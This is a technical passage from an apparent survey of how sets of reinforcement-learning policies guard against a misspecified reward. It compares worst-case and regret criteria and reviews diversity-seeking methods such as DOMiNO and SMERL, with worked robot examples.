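This is surprising, because the selector is given the true weights before choosing and the mixture doesn't use them. But the active policies tie under the worst weights, so having the weights doesn't help the selector there. It does help under almost any other weights. With w = (0.6, −0.8), the selector picks the first action and gets 0.6, while the mixture gets 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This difference affects regret but not the worst-case value.

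The follow-up paper also shows that the algorithm's steps are those of a known optimisation method, fully corrective Frank–Wolfe, applied to finding the shortest ψ. The weights w̄ point away from the shortest mixture found so far, and the next policy is the one that goes furthest in that direction. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best worst-case value grows only with log(1/ε).

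Such fast convergence is a drawback for anyone who wants a varied set. Zahavy and colleagues used the worst-case reward to diversify near-optimal policies for a standing walker, but saw no further variety after about three rounds. They suspect that the minimax result also explains why their earlier sets had so few active policies. To fix this, they explicitly rewarded differences between policies.

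Alegre and colleagues saw the algorithm stop early in their own tests, where the weights were non-negative and added up to 1. In Deep Sea Treasure, it learned nothing new once it had solved the task with the lowest achievable value. Only time counts in that task, so the best policy is to head for the nearest treasure. The same policy earns more if the treasure has any weight, so it already achieves the best possible worst-case value on its own. Adding the policies for the other nine treasures can't improve that value, although each of them is best under some weights. In a larger game with four rooms, the algorithm did better than its competitors for the first five rounds and then stopped improving.

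### Where a set does guarantee more

The minimax argument needs a convex class of rewards, and the true reward may not come from one. In the delivery robot example, P1 is at (100, 10, 0) and P2 is at (98, 0, 10). If exactly one office needs quiet, the true weights are either (1, −3, 0) or (1, 0, −3). A selector who learns which office it is gets at least 98, as before. The best mixture of the two policies is the even one, which guarantees only 99 − 15 = 84.

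Now suppose the offices can share the sensitivity in any proportion, with weights (1, −3q, −3(1 − q)) for some q between 0 and 1. P1 is then worth 100 − 30q and P2 is worth 68 + 30q. At q = 0.53 both are worth 84, so the set guarantees no more than the mixture. A set therefore has the better guarantee when the true reward is one of a few distinct alternatives with nothing in between. If a designer replaces those alternatives with a convex class, perhaps because that makes step 2 easier to solve, the set's advantage disappears from the calculation even though it still exists in the actual building.

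The mixture's guarantee also holds only on average. If the east office is the sensitive one, a robot that tosses a coin each morning earns 70 on some days and 98 on others. The average of 84 offers little protection if a single bad day would do serious harm.

Ruling out randomisation also changes the comparison. In the two-action world, each action alone guarantees −1 and the pair guarantees −0.71. People may well want to rule out randomisation, for example because they need to predict what a robot will do. In operations research, Kurtz (2021) studies this version of the problem in *Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty*. The paper considers plans made up of n yes-or-no decisions, such as evacuation routes, which someone must prepare before the costs are certain. If the possible costs form a convex set, k prepared plans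 guarantee exactly as much as the best mixture of k plans. More plans can improve the guarantee only up to k = n. Finding the best set of plans is NP-hard for every fixed k, which means that no efficient method is known. When k is at least n, the best set can be found efficiently whenever the problem with known costs can be solved efficiently.

The same argument shows that at most d policies are needed, where d is the number of features. With ten features, ten deterministic policies can reach the best possible worst-case value, whereas covering a ball at a radius of 1/4 took at least a million. The worst-case criterion needs far fewer because it is a much weaker requirement.

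### What the selector knows and what the proxy shows

In the objective, the policy is chosen from the set after the weights are fixed. This order assumes that the agent observes the reward at test time, as Zahavy and colleagues state explicitly. If the selector learned nothing about the reward, the problem would reduce to training one policy for the worst case.

Real selectors will be somewhere in between. Suppose the selector works with estimated weights that differ from the true ones by at most δ in length. If the selector picks policy i and the best member is policy j, the first derivation of the previous section carries over and gives

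loss ≤ δ‖ψⱼ − ψᵢ‖.

The more the members differ, the more reward a selector can lose by misjudging. A selector who believes the west office needs quiet, when the east one does, picks P1 and gets 70 instead of 98.

The full ball of rewards raises a different problem, because it contains the exact opposite of every sensible reward. All three features of the delivery robot are non-negative, so the worst weights for P1 penalize deliveries as well as noise. With weights of length 1, its worst-case value is −√(100² + 10²), or about −100. A robot that never leaves its dock has ψ = (0, 0, 0) and a worst-case value of 0. No set can do better, so by this measure the best protection is a robot that does nothing. Using the full ball discards good evidence about the true reward, since the engineer chose packages as the proxy because people want their packages.

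The engineer could make the guarantee meaningful by narrowing the class, for example by fixing the weight of packages at 1 and letting only the noise weights vary, as in the calculation with q. Zahavy and colleagues define their problem for any convex class, and step 2 remains a convex problem. However, the proof of strict improvement relies on the round shape of the ball, so with the smaller class an added policy may leave v̄ unchanged. The smaller class is also still convex, so one randomised policy again matches the worst-case value of any set, and narrowing the class gives no reason to prefer a set.

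### Aiming at every reward instead of the worst

A set can also aim to do well under all weights. Each policy is at least good near the weights it was trained for. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, restate a bound for GPI that makes this precise. Converted to per-step averages, and leaving out errors in estimating ψ, it is

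shortfall under w ≤ 2 · φ_max · minᵢ ‖w − wᵢ‖,

where wᵢ are the training weights of policy i and φ_max is the greatest length of φ in any step. The set-max policy obeys the same bound, by the argument of the first derivation. Spreading the training weights evenly would thus protect against every reward, but the number of policies would grow exponentially with d.

Under strong assumptions, d policies are enough. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, train one policy per feature, which collects that feature and avoids all others. They prove that GPI on this set earns the highest possible total reward under any weights if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can collect each feature without touching the rest. Their total is undiscounted, so collecting features slowly doesn't lower it. When Alegre and colleagues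 tested the method with discounting in the four-room game, it performed poorly.

The 2025 paper reduces the number of policies in another way, by adding a learned controller that gives GPI different weights in different states. A few trained policies can then produce many behaviours. In a simulated mining task with three features, the method came close to the optimum with two or three policies. Because it relies on recombining policies, it doesn't help a person who wants to choose among complete ones.

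Alegre and colleagues (2022) keep complete policies but change the rule for what to train next. Their algorithm looks for the weights under which the set may fall furthest short of the best achievable value, rather than those where the set's value is lowest. The largest shortfall always occurs either at the edge of the class or at weights where the best member changes from one policy to another, so there are only finitely many candidates to check. The algorithm stops when the set contains a best policy for every weighting. On a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets, it solved the problem in five rounds, while the worst-case algorithm had not caught up after three times as many.

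## Measuring a policy set by regret

The largest shortfall from the best achievable value, which guides the 2022 algorithm of Alegre and colleagues, is the regret of the set. For candidate weights w, let v*(w) be the highest value that any achievable policy has under w. Then

regret of the set = max over w of [ v*(w) − max over i of (ψᵢ · w) ].

If a set of robot policies has a regret of 2 packages, then for every candidate reward the set contains a policy within 2 packages of the best. If its regret is 0, it contains a best policy for each reward.

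### Why several policies beat one again

In the two-action world with weights of length at most 1, the even mixture and the set of both actions have the same worst-case value, −0.71, but different regrets. Under the weights (1/√2, −1/√2), the first action has a value of 1/√2 and the mixture has a value of 0, so the mixture's regret is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No other single policy does better, because a policy that takes the first action with probability p has a regret of √2 · max(p, 1 − p). The set of both actions has a regret of 0, since one of the two is best under any weights.

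When policies are measured by value, one mixture is as good as a set, because value is linear in the weights and the minimax theorem applies. The theorem doesn't apply to regret, because regret depends on v*(w), which is the maximum of many linear functions and therefore convex.

With weights from the whole unit ball, regret is also a distance. Let C be the set of all mixtures of the members. The most that any weights can favour an achievable ψ over every member is

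max_w minᵢ (ψ − ψᵢ) · w = min_{c in C} ‖ψ − c‖,

by the same exchange of minimum and maximum as before. The regret is thus the distance from C to the achievable ψ furthest from it. The worst-case value depends only on the point of C nearest the origin, so it stops improving once C contains the achievable ψ with the shortest length. Regret can keep falling until C fills the whole achievable region.

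A narrower class of rewards gives the same contrast. Suppose the delivery robot can also drive slowly, which makes its motor quieter. As before, the weights are (1, −3q, −3(1 − q)), where q is the east office's share of the sensitivity to noise.

| Policy | ψ (packages, east noise, west noise) | Value at q = 0 | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (100, 10, 0) | 100 | 85 | 70 |
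| P2 | (98, 0, 10) | 68 | 83 | 98 |
| Slow | (93, 1, 1) | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Assume that the robot can only follow these policies, stay in its dock or mix these options. The slow policy guarantees 90, and no set can guarantee more, because no option is worth more than 90 at q = 0.5. Adding P1 and P2 therefore doesn't improve the worst-case value. But the slow policy alone has a regret of 10 when only the west office is sensitive. The best mixture, which follows P1 on one day in fifteen and drives slowly otherwise, only reduces the regret to 9.3. The set of all three policies has a regret of 0.

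Regret also avoids the odd conclusion that the best protection is a robot that never leaves its dock. Over the full ball of weights, the dock policy alone has a regret of 100.5, which is its distance from P1. Adding P1 to the set lowers the regret to 14.0 but leaves the worst-case value at 0.

### Optimistic linear support

The convex coverage sets described earlier have a regret of 0, and the regret of an approximate one is at most its permitted shortfall. Optimistic linear support is a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning for building such sets, and Alegre and colleagues adapted it to successor features. For the delivery robot, it works as follows:

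1. Train a policy at each edge of the class. This gives P1 at q = 0, with a value of 100, and P2 at q = 1, with a value of 98.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best member of the set changes. P1 and P2 tie at q = 0.53, where both are worth 84.
3. Work out how good an undiscovered policy could be there. Any policy's value is linear in q, and it can't exceed 100 at q = 0 or 98 at q = 1. At q = 0.53, it therefore can't exceed 98.9, so the set falls short by at most 14.9.
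4. Train a policy at the corner with the largest possible shortfall. Here this gives the slow policy, which is worth 90, so the actual shortfall was 6.
5. Repeat from step 2. The slow policy ties with P1 at q = 0.33 and with P2 at q = 0.73, where the possible shortfalls are 3.8 and 3.4. Training at both corners finds nothing worth more than 90, and the algorithm stops.

The method is called optimistic because step 3 assumes the best policy that earlier training hasn't ruled out. A designer who accepts a regret of 4 packages could stop after three rounds of training, without checking the last two corners.

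Only the corners need checking because one member of the set is best everywhere between two neighbouring corners. Between them, the set's value is linear and v*(w) is convex, so the gap between the two values is largest at one of the two corners. Alegre and colleagues take the general theorem from Cheng, who proved it in 1988 for a related planning problem.

The number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corner weights, and both can be large when there are many features. If training only finds policies within ε of the best, the final regret is at most ε.

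In their experiments, Alegre and colleagues measured average value under random weights instead of regret. In one test with the simulated arm, they drew new weights every 10,000 steps and let GPI combine the policies from each set without further training. The sets from optimistic linear support earned at least as much as those from competing methods. But during the first six rounds on the arm, the worst-case algorithm's set covered a larger volume of possible trade-offs between the features.

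### Planning when the reward is uncertain

Researchers applied regret to uncertain rewards before anyone used it to compare sets of policies. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier assume that the designer knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. They look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all rewards within these bounds. They prefer regret to worst-case value because regret penalizes a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward within the bounds.

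The designer can lower the regret further by asking a person about the reward, for example whether a certain action in a certain state is worth at least b. Regan and Boutilier tried this in 20 random worlds with 50 state-action pairs each. Their method asks first about rewards that are very uncertain and that the current policy or its strongest rival often collects. On average, it brought the regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions, with 68% of the original uncertainty about the reward remaining. A simpler method, which always asked about the most uncertain reward, left only 16% of the uncertainty but lowered the regret more slowly. Much of a reward function can thus remain unknown without affecting which policy is best. However, the simulated person in these tests never gave a wrong answer.

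Regan and Boutilier's next paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), moves from one policy to a set. They call a policy nondominated if it is best under at least one candidate reward. The set of all nondominated policies has a regret of 0 because it contains a best policy for every candidate reward. They define the error of an incomplete set as its largest shortfall under any candidate reward, which is the set's regret. They use such sets to compute the single policy with the smallest regret, and prove that an incomplete set with error ε leads to a policy whose regret is at most 2ε above the minimum.

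Regan and Boutilier's algorithm builds the set by taking a policy already in it and changing the first action in one state. It then searches for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy in the set. If it finds one, it computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the set. They prove that the set is complete once no such change exists for any member.

### How many policies are enough

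The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many parts of the reward are uncertain. In random worlds with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found these averages:

| Uncertain reward parameters | Nondominated policies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 760 |
| 8 | 6,116 |

The size of the world mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, the average rose only from 3.5 to 11 as the number of states increased from 4 to 64.

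Approximate sets can be much smaller. With six parameters and 256 states, 500 policies were enough to compute the smallest regret a single policy can achieve to within 2%. A computer can easily handle 500 policies, but a person can't inspect them all. A later paper by Regan and Boutilier, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, removes and adds policies as a person's answers narrow down the reward.

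Database researchers have a similar problem when they choose a few items to show a user out of thousands. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* considers users who score each item by a weighted sum of its attributes. It proves that k well-chosen items keep the regret, as a share of the best item's score, below a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the database.

A result from operations research gives a much smaller number, but for worst-case value. Buchheim and Kurtz (2016), in *Min–max–min robust combinatorial optimization*, imagine a parcel service that prepares several delivery tours and picks one each morning according to the traffic. They prove the limit given earlier for convex sets of costs, which is that n prepared plans are enough if a plan consists of n yes-or-no decisions, or n + 1 if the total also includes an uncertain fixed cost. In practice, far fewer were often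 enough. For problems with 750 decisions, their algorithm needed on average between 15 and 243 plans under one model of uncertainty and between 1 and 25 under another.

They also give an example with two roads to the same destination, in which a parameter α controls how far the possible costs extend in one direction. The best single road has a worst-case cost of √(4 + α)/5, which is 2 when α = 96, while someone who can choose between the two roads has a cost of at most 1/3. This is an advantage only over a traveller who must always take the same road, because one who randomly takes the first road two thirds of the time also has an average cost of at most 1/3.

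This limit on the number of plans doesn't hold for regret. In Deep Sea Treasure, which has only two features, one policy was enough for the worst-case value, but a regret of 0 requires all ten policies. *Min max min robust (relative) regret combinatorial optimization* (Crema, 2020) applies Buchheim and Kurtz's approach to regret. *Absolute regret of implicitly defined sets for combinatorial optimization problems* (2022) looks for the set of a given size with the smallest regret when each cost lies in a known interval.

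A few policies can remove most of the regret. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of policies for an environment that is fixed but unknown, with a known reward. In one example, an actuator, a device that moves part of a machine, has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1. The engineer can set its calibration c to any multiple of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². A single calibration of 1/2 has a regret of 1/4, because if p = 0 the actuator succeeds with probability 3/4, while c = 0 would have made success certain. The three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 together have a regret of 1/16, and five calibrations spaced 1/4 apart have a regret of 1/64.

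Halving the spacing divides the regret by four here because the loss grows with the square of the error. But this example has only one unknown number, and the number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, as it did with features.

Engelen and colleagues also tested larger problems, each with two unknown parameters. They divided the possible environments into 100 cells, computed the best policy for the centre of each, and estimated how much every policy would lose in every cell. They then grouped policies with similar losses and kept one from each group. One of the tasks was to control the climate in a data centre, and another was to fly a drone in wind. The regrets were:

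| Policies kept | Data centre | Largest drone task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The second policy removed 73% of the regret in the data centre and 87% in the drone task. The absolute gain was small because values in the data centre can reach 2,080 and the single policy lost less than 1% of that. The true regrets may be somewhat higher, since Engelen and colleagues estimated them from random samples of 1,000 environments.

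Small sets also did well when the uncertainty was about how to weigh the interests of different people. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) consider a policy that affects several groups, each with its own reward. They measure welfare as a generalised mean of the groups' rewards, with a parameter p that determines how much weight the worst-off get. Welfare is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the reward of the worst-off group at p = −∞. They want a set that contains, for every p up to 1, a policy that achieves at least a fraction c of the best possible welfare for that p.

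The number of policies this takes doesn't depend on the number of groups. For a fixed outcome, raising p never lowers the mean. So as p rises, a policy that was best at one p keeps at least a share c of the best welfare until the best welfare has grown by a factor of 1/c. If a group's largest possible reward is κ times its smallest, the best welfare can grow by at most a factor of κ over the whole range of p. About ln κ / ln(1/c) policies are therefore enough, or 22 when κ = 10 and c = 0.9. Kim and colleagues prove a limit of this order for their algorithm.

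Their experiments needed even fewer policies. In a simulation of disaster relief for twelve groups of neighbourhoods, one policy reached a share of 0.706, two reached 0.904 and five reached 1.000. In a test that used a health programme in India, where a policy decides which mothers get a call from a health worker, one policy reached 0.924 and seven reached 1.000. In a simulated taxi task, ten policies reached 0.99, but eight reached only 0.87, less than the 0.97 that three reached, probably because of randomness in training.

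These shares compare the set with the best policy in a finite pool that Kim and colleagues had already trained, so a better policy outside the pool would lower them. Also, only one number in the reward, p, is uncertain. Ten policies may therefore be enough when people disagree only about how much the worst-off should count, but we can't expect ten to be enough when many reward weights are unknown, since eight reward parameters gave thousands of nondominated policies.

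### How hard it is to find the best set

Moving the outer two of the actuator's three evenly spaced calibrations to 1/8 and 7/8 lowers the regret from 1/16 to 1/32. Finding the best set is hard in larger problems, and sometimes even checking a proposed set is hard. *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) proves that computing the worst-case cost of a given set of plans is NP-hard in the setting it studies.

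Engelen and colleagues prove stronger results for uncertain environments. Checking whether a given set keeps its regret below a chosen limit is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. This is true even if the policies don't randomise, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. Finding a set of at most k policies that meets the limit is as hard as deciding whether some of the variables in such a statement can be given real values that make it true for all real values of the rest. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve every case of either problem, though methods such as grouping policies can still produce useful sets.

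The difficulty is that a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. One example compares two policies in a world where an uncertain step has probability x. The difference in value is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. Checking only the extreme environments would therefore miss the largest difference.

When the reward is uncertain but the environment is known, value is linear in the weights, so these proofs don't apply. With only a few features, a designer can compute a set's regret by training one policy at each corner weight and at each edge point of the class, but there may be too many corners if there are many features. Regan and Boutilier note that finding even the single policy with the smallest regret is NP-hard when the reward is uncertain.

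The definition of regret carries over from environments to rewards, and a set's regret is still never higher than that of its best single member. The grouping method should also work, with cells of possible weights in place of cells of environments. It would take less computation, because the successor features give a policy's value under any weights without another simulation. But the regrets in the table are specific to the data centre and the drone, so we can't tell from them how quickly regret would fall for an uncertain reward.

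### Choosing the best member at no cost

All these figures assume that someone always identifies the best policy in the set, and does so without effort. Engelen and colleagues state this assumption and separately measure the effort needed to find the best policy.

Because regret doesn't count any difficulty in choosing among the policies, adding a policy to the set can never raise it. But a real selector can do worse with more options. The delivery robot's selector who was wrong about which office needs quiet got 70 from P1, but would have got 90 if only the slow policy had been available.

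## Training policies to differ while still scoring well

The threshold α limits how much a selector can lose if the proxy turns out to be right. Training then has to make the policies as different as possible without letting any of them fall below the threshold:

maximise Diversity(ψ₁, …, ψₙ) subject to vᵢ ≥ α · v* for every policy i

Here vᵢ is the proxy value of policy i and v* is the best achievable proxy value. Zahavy and colleagues introduced this problem in 2021 with a method called Diverse Successive Policies, and a year later published a second, DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality). The 2021 paper mentions a use closely related to reward misspecification. Engineers who want a robot to walk don't know in advance which reward will produce the walk they want, so they often train on a first guess, look at the result, adjust the reward and retrain. A diverse set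 would give them several ways of walking to choose from at each attempt.

### Adding one policy at a time

Diverse Successive Policies trains its first policy on the proxy alone and takes that policy's value as v*. Each later policy must meet the threshold while maximising a diversity reward that depends on the earlier policies' successor features.

Zahavy and colleagues compared four diversity rewards. One was the worst-case reward from their earlier algorithm, which soon stopped adding variety. Another rewarded a policy for visiting states that reveal which member of the set is acting. It produced some variety, but less than the other two, which they designed themselves. They suspect that small differences already make ordinary near-optimal policies easy to tell apart, which leaves little incentive to look for larger differences.

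Their own rewards encourage a policy to collect features that the existing policies don't. The "average" reward is −φ · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the mean of the existing policies' successor features. Opposite behaviors can cancel in this mean. If one policy moves left and another moves right at the same speed, their velocities sum to zero, and the next policy can copy either without penalty. The "minimum" reward is the smallest value of −φ · ψₖ across the existing policies k, so a step that closely resembles any one of them gets little reward.

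With α = 0.9, the minimum reward produced the eight ways of standing described earlier. For walking, the average reward produced gaits with one leg lifted, with high knees, and with the heels kicked up to the buttocks. All but one of the walker's policies met the threshold.

### DOMiNO's diversity reward

DOMiNO trains all policies at once. A single neural network receives the policy's number as an extra input, and the agent draws this number at random at the start of each episode. Policy 1 again trains on the proxy alone and supplies v*. Training pushes every other policy i away from the policy with the closest successor features by increasing ½‖ψᵢ − ψ_nearest‖².

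Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, so Zahavy and colleagues take the derivative of this quantity with respect to the occupancy measure. Since ψᵢ = Σ dᵢ(s, a) · φ(s, a), taking action a in state s slightly more often shifts ψᵢ in the direction of φ(s, a). The derivative is

diversity reward = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_nearest).

For the cleaning robot, ψ is (0.50, 0.40) for the direct policy and (0.45, 0.10) for the roundabout one. The difference is (−0.05, −0.30), so the roundabout policy receives −0.05 whenever it cleans a tile and −0.30 whenever it blocks someone. The −0.30 encourages the robot to keep out of people's way, but the −0.05 discourages it from cleaning, so under this reward alone it would do best to stand in an empty corner. The threshold rules that out because it requires a proxy value of 0.414, and an idle robot's is 0.

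The successor features change during training, so DOMiNO keeps updating the reward. The policies can end up poorly spread out, because moving away from the nearest policy doesn't always lead to the farthest point. Suppose a single feature can range from 0 to 10 and the nearest policy is at 4. A policy that starts at 3 moves down to 0, where the distance is 4, although the distance at 10 would have been 6. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a distance, unlike minimising it, is not a convex problem, and they rely on experiments to show that the method works anyway.

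A second version has a target distance ℓ₀, modelled on the forces between atoms:

diversity reward = (1 − (ℓᵢ / ℓ₀)³) · φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_nearest)

Here ℓᵢ is the current distance from the nearest policy. At half the target distance, the first factor is 0.875 and the policy moves away. At the target distance, the factor is 0, so training can focus on the proxy. Beyond the target distance, the factor is negative and pulls the policy back.

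The target distance ℓ₀ connects this approach to the covering argument. Suppose the policies are at least ℓ₀ apart and no other near-optimal policy is that far from all of them. Every near-optimal policy then lies within ℓ₀ of a member of the set. If the truly best policy is near-optimal, the best member loses at most ℓ₀‖w_true‖ under the true reward. However, a designer can't easily check whether training has missed a distant near-optimal policy.

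### Keeping every policy above the threshold

Each policy trains on a mixture of the two rewards:

reward = σ · proxy reward + (1 − σ) · diversity reward

The share σ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the penalty for violating the constraint. When a policy's value falls below αv*, its multiplier rises and the proxy gets more weight, and when the value is above αv*, weight shifts to diversity. Each policy after the first has its own multiplier, which changes throughout training.

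In general, a fixed σ can't solve the constrained problem, though it would be simpler. Suppose the cleaning robot can only follow the direct policy, stand idle or mix the two, and the diversity reward favours idling. With α = 0.9, the most diverse option that meets the threshold is to follow the direct policy 90% of the time. But with a fixed σ, the combined value is linear in this percentage, so the best choice is either 0% or 100%, except at one exact σ where all percentages tie. When Zahavy and colleagues varied the fixed weight in the standing task, their sets similarly jumped from varied but poor policies to good but uniform ones.

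With the adjustable multiplier, the policies scored about as well as α required, whatever the size of the set. Lowering α usually increased diversity, with some exceptions in the walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that it may be easier to walk in different ways than to half-walk in different ways, because half-walking is less stable. They also suggest that training pushes each policy's value down until it only just meets the threshold.

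Pushing values down like this weakens protection against a wrong reward. The delivery robot's P2 delivers 98 packages and makes no noise in the east office. A policy that is equally quiet there but delivers only 90 packages is further from P1 than P2 is, because it does less work. With α = 0.9, DOMiNO's diversity reward is higher for that policy than for P2, so the selector who needs quiet in the east office gets 90 packages delivered instead of 98.

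The balance is harder to maintain in complex tasks. In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) tried to learn several driving styles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and found Lagrange multipliers unsatisfactory. They also note a tradeoff in how DOMiNO measures ψ. Running averages keep training stable, but each task needs its own average. Predicting ψ with a network lets the method handle more tasks but makes training less stable, because the network has one more thing to learn. Their method, DUPLEX, scales the diversity reward to match the size of the proxy reward and fades it out smoothly as a policy's value drops. In their experiments, only DUPLEX learned driving styles that were both different and competitive.

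### SMERL and the changes it can handle

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, had earlier proposed a simple switch. Their method, SMERL, always pays the proxy reward and adds a diversity reward only when the policy's total proxy reward is within ε of the optimum. The diversity reward comes from a discriminator, a second network that looks at a state and guesses which policy is acting:

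diversity reward = log q(i | s) − log p(i)

Here q(i | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct policy i after seeing state s, and p(i) is the probability of guessing i without seeing the state. With five policies, each earns log 5, or about 1.6, in a state that identifies it with certainty, and 0 in a state that gives no information about which policy is running.

SMERL requires the optimal value in advance, so Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent to estimate it. The designer also has to choose the weight of the diversity reward. When Zahavy and colleagues combined SMERL's switch with their own diversity reward, a weight they had tuned for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of any other size.

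Kumar and colleagues define precisely which changed tasks such a set can handle. The best policy for the changed task must meet two conditions:

1. In the original task, it earns at most ε less than the optimum.
2. It produces the same distribution of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, in both tasks.

Their example is a walk through a forest. If something blocks the shortest path, the best remaining path may be only slightly longer, and walking it is the same whether or not the shortest one is open. They prove that the best policy for every such task is among the near-optimal policies of the original task, and that every deterministic near-optimal policy of the original is best for some such task. Under mild assumptions and with enough policies, maximising diversity among near-optimal policies also gives the best worst-case result over all these tasks.

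The definition allows the reward to change. If only the reward changes, the second condition holds automatically, because a policy behaves the same way in the same environment. The first condition then requires the truly best policy to be near-optimal under the proxy, as the threshold α also does. The theory therefore covers a wrong reward as long as the error is small enough to meet that condition. But the converse result implies that a set with a best policy for every such task would have to contain every deterministic near-optimal policy. In the 6×6 grid, that includes a policy for each of the 252 shortest routes.

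### Tests with altered bodies and environments

Kumar and colleagues used SMERL to train five policies each for a simulated cheetah, walker and hopper. They changed the environments by adding obstacles, pushing a joint or switching off some motors. In each altered environment, they tried every policy once and evaluated the one with the highest reward. SMERL did at least as well in all these tests as one or five policies trained without a diversity reward, though each method had only three training runs.

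Their results for the cheetah show how little the training score can reveal about which policy will do best later. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
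| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best with no force but second worst at a force of 300, while Policy 3 was the worst with no force but by far the best at 500. All five did badly at 900. In a published NeurIPS review of *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), one reviewer objected that the test environments seemed designed to suit the method, and expected the method to work only in environments fairly similar to the original.

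In a larger test of DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues trained sets of ten policies with α = 0.9 for walking and standing. They then changed the body or the physics in four ways, and in a fifth test they repeatedly disabled two joints for short periods. They tried each policy ten times in the altered environment, then evaluated the one with the highest reward over 40 more trials. They repeated the whole procedure with 20 training seeds (different random starts).

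Under small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the original reward. Under large changes, it got 1.5 to 2 times as much reward. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, because they all learned the same behaviour. Every method's reward fell as the changes grew, so twice the single policy's reward could still be a low score. Only about 30 trials in total, or three per policy, were enough to select a policy that beat the single policy.

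These results are good evidence that a diverse set of policies helps when the body or the environment changes. They are not direct evidence that it protects against a wrong reward, because Zahavy and colleagues still chose the policy by the original reward. If the reward were wrong and the environment unchanged, this procedure would normally pick policy 1, which trained on the proxy alone. Protection against a wrong reward also requires policies that differ in the features to which the proxy gives the wrong weight.

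### Tests that change the reward

Few experiments with these methods come close to testing a changed reward. In one, Zahavy and colleagues trained a walker without any task reward, then measured how well its policies scored on standing. This tests whether useful behaviour can appear by chance in a varied set. Neither this experiment nor their earlier one with 500 random rewards tested a set whose members all score well on a misleading reward, because neither used a proxy reward.

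Leon and colleagues vary both the task requirements and the physical conditions during training, then test simulated robots with gravity and height limits outside the training range. But the agent receives a description of the current requirements and conditions as an input, and someone who has unknowingly written a wrong reward can't supply one.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL's robustness and predictability depend on how well the task reward matches what people want from the task, because SMERL learns several ways to optimise that reward.

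A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. In the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, a researcher could train ten policies that each reach 90% of the best average speed, then choose the one with the shortest commutes. The set would have protected against the wrong reward if it contained a policy that lets cars merge from the ramp. None of the experiments on Diverse Successive Policies, DOMiNO or SMERL included this kind of test.

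### When variety is trivial or gamed

A diversity measure is itself a proxy for the differences that people might care about. It can reward trivial differences, such as the mirror images in the pole-balancing task. It also depends on units. If a designer records one feature in centimetres instead of metres, differences in that feature become 100 times as large, and training may neglect everything else.

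Even with well-chosen features, the formula can favour a set with a duplicate policy over one whose policies all differ. Zahavy and colleagues score a set by half the sum of each member's squared distance from its nearest neighbour. Suppose three policies differ only in the share of noise they make in the east office. If the shares are 0, ½ and 1, each policy is ½ away from its nearest neighbour, and the squares add up to 0.75. If two identical policies have a share of 0 and the third has a share of 1, the squares add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. DOMiNO's training reward largely avoids this problem because each policy increases only its own distance, so a policy that starts between the other two settles in the middle.

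One response is to learn the features, which Zahavy and colleagues tried using the internal representation of the agent's own network. Sets of policies trained on the recorded joint positions and velocities had a diversity of 1.21 in those features and 2.14 in the learned ones. Sets trained on the learned features scored 1.01 and 2.35, respectively. Each kind of training produced more diversity by its own measure, but the differences were moderate.

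In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) start from the occupancy measure instead. They apply many random cosine functions to the states and actions that a policy visits and average the results. They prove that the distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard distance between their occupancy measures. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which good policies vary most, divides the space they span into cells and looks for the best policy in each cell. This approach comes from quality-diversity optimisation, which grew out of evolutionary algorithms. It can produce thousands of policies.

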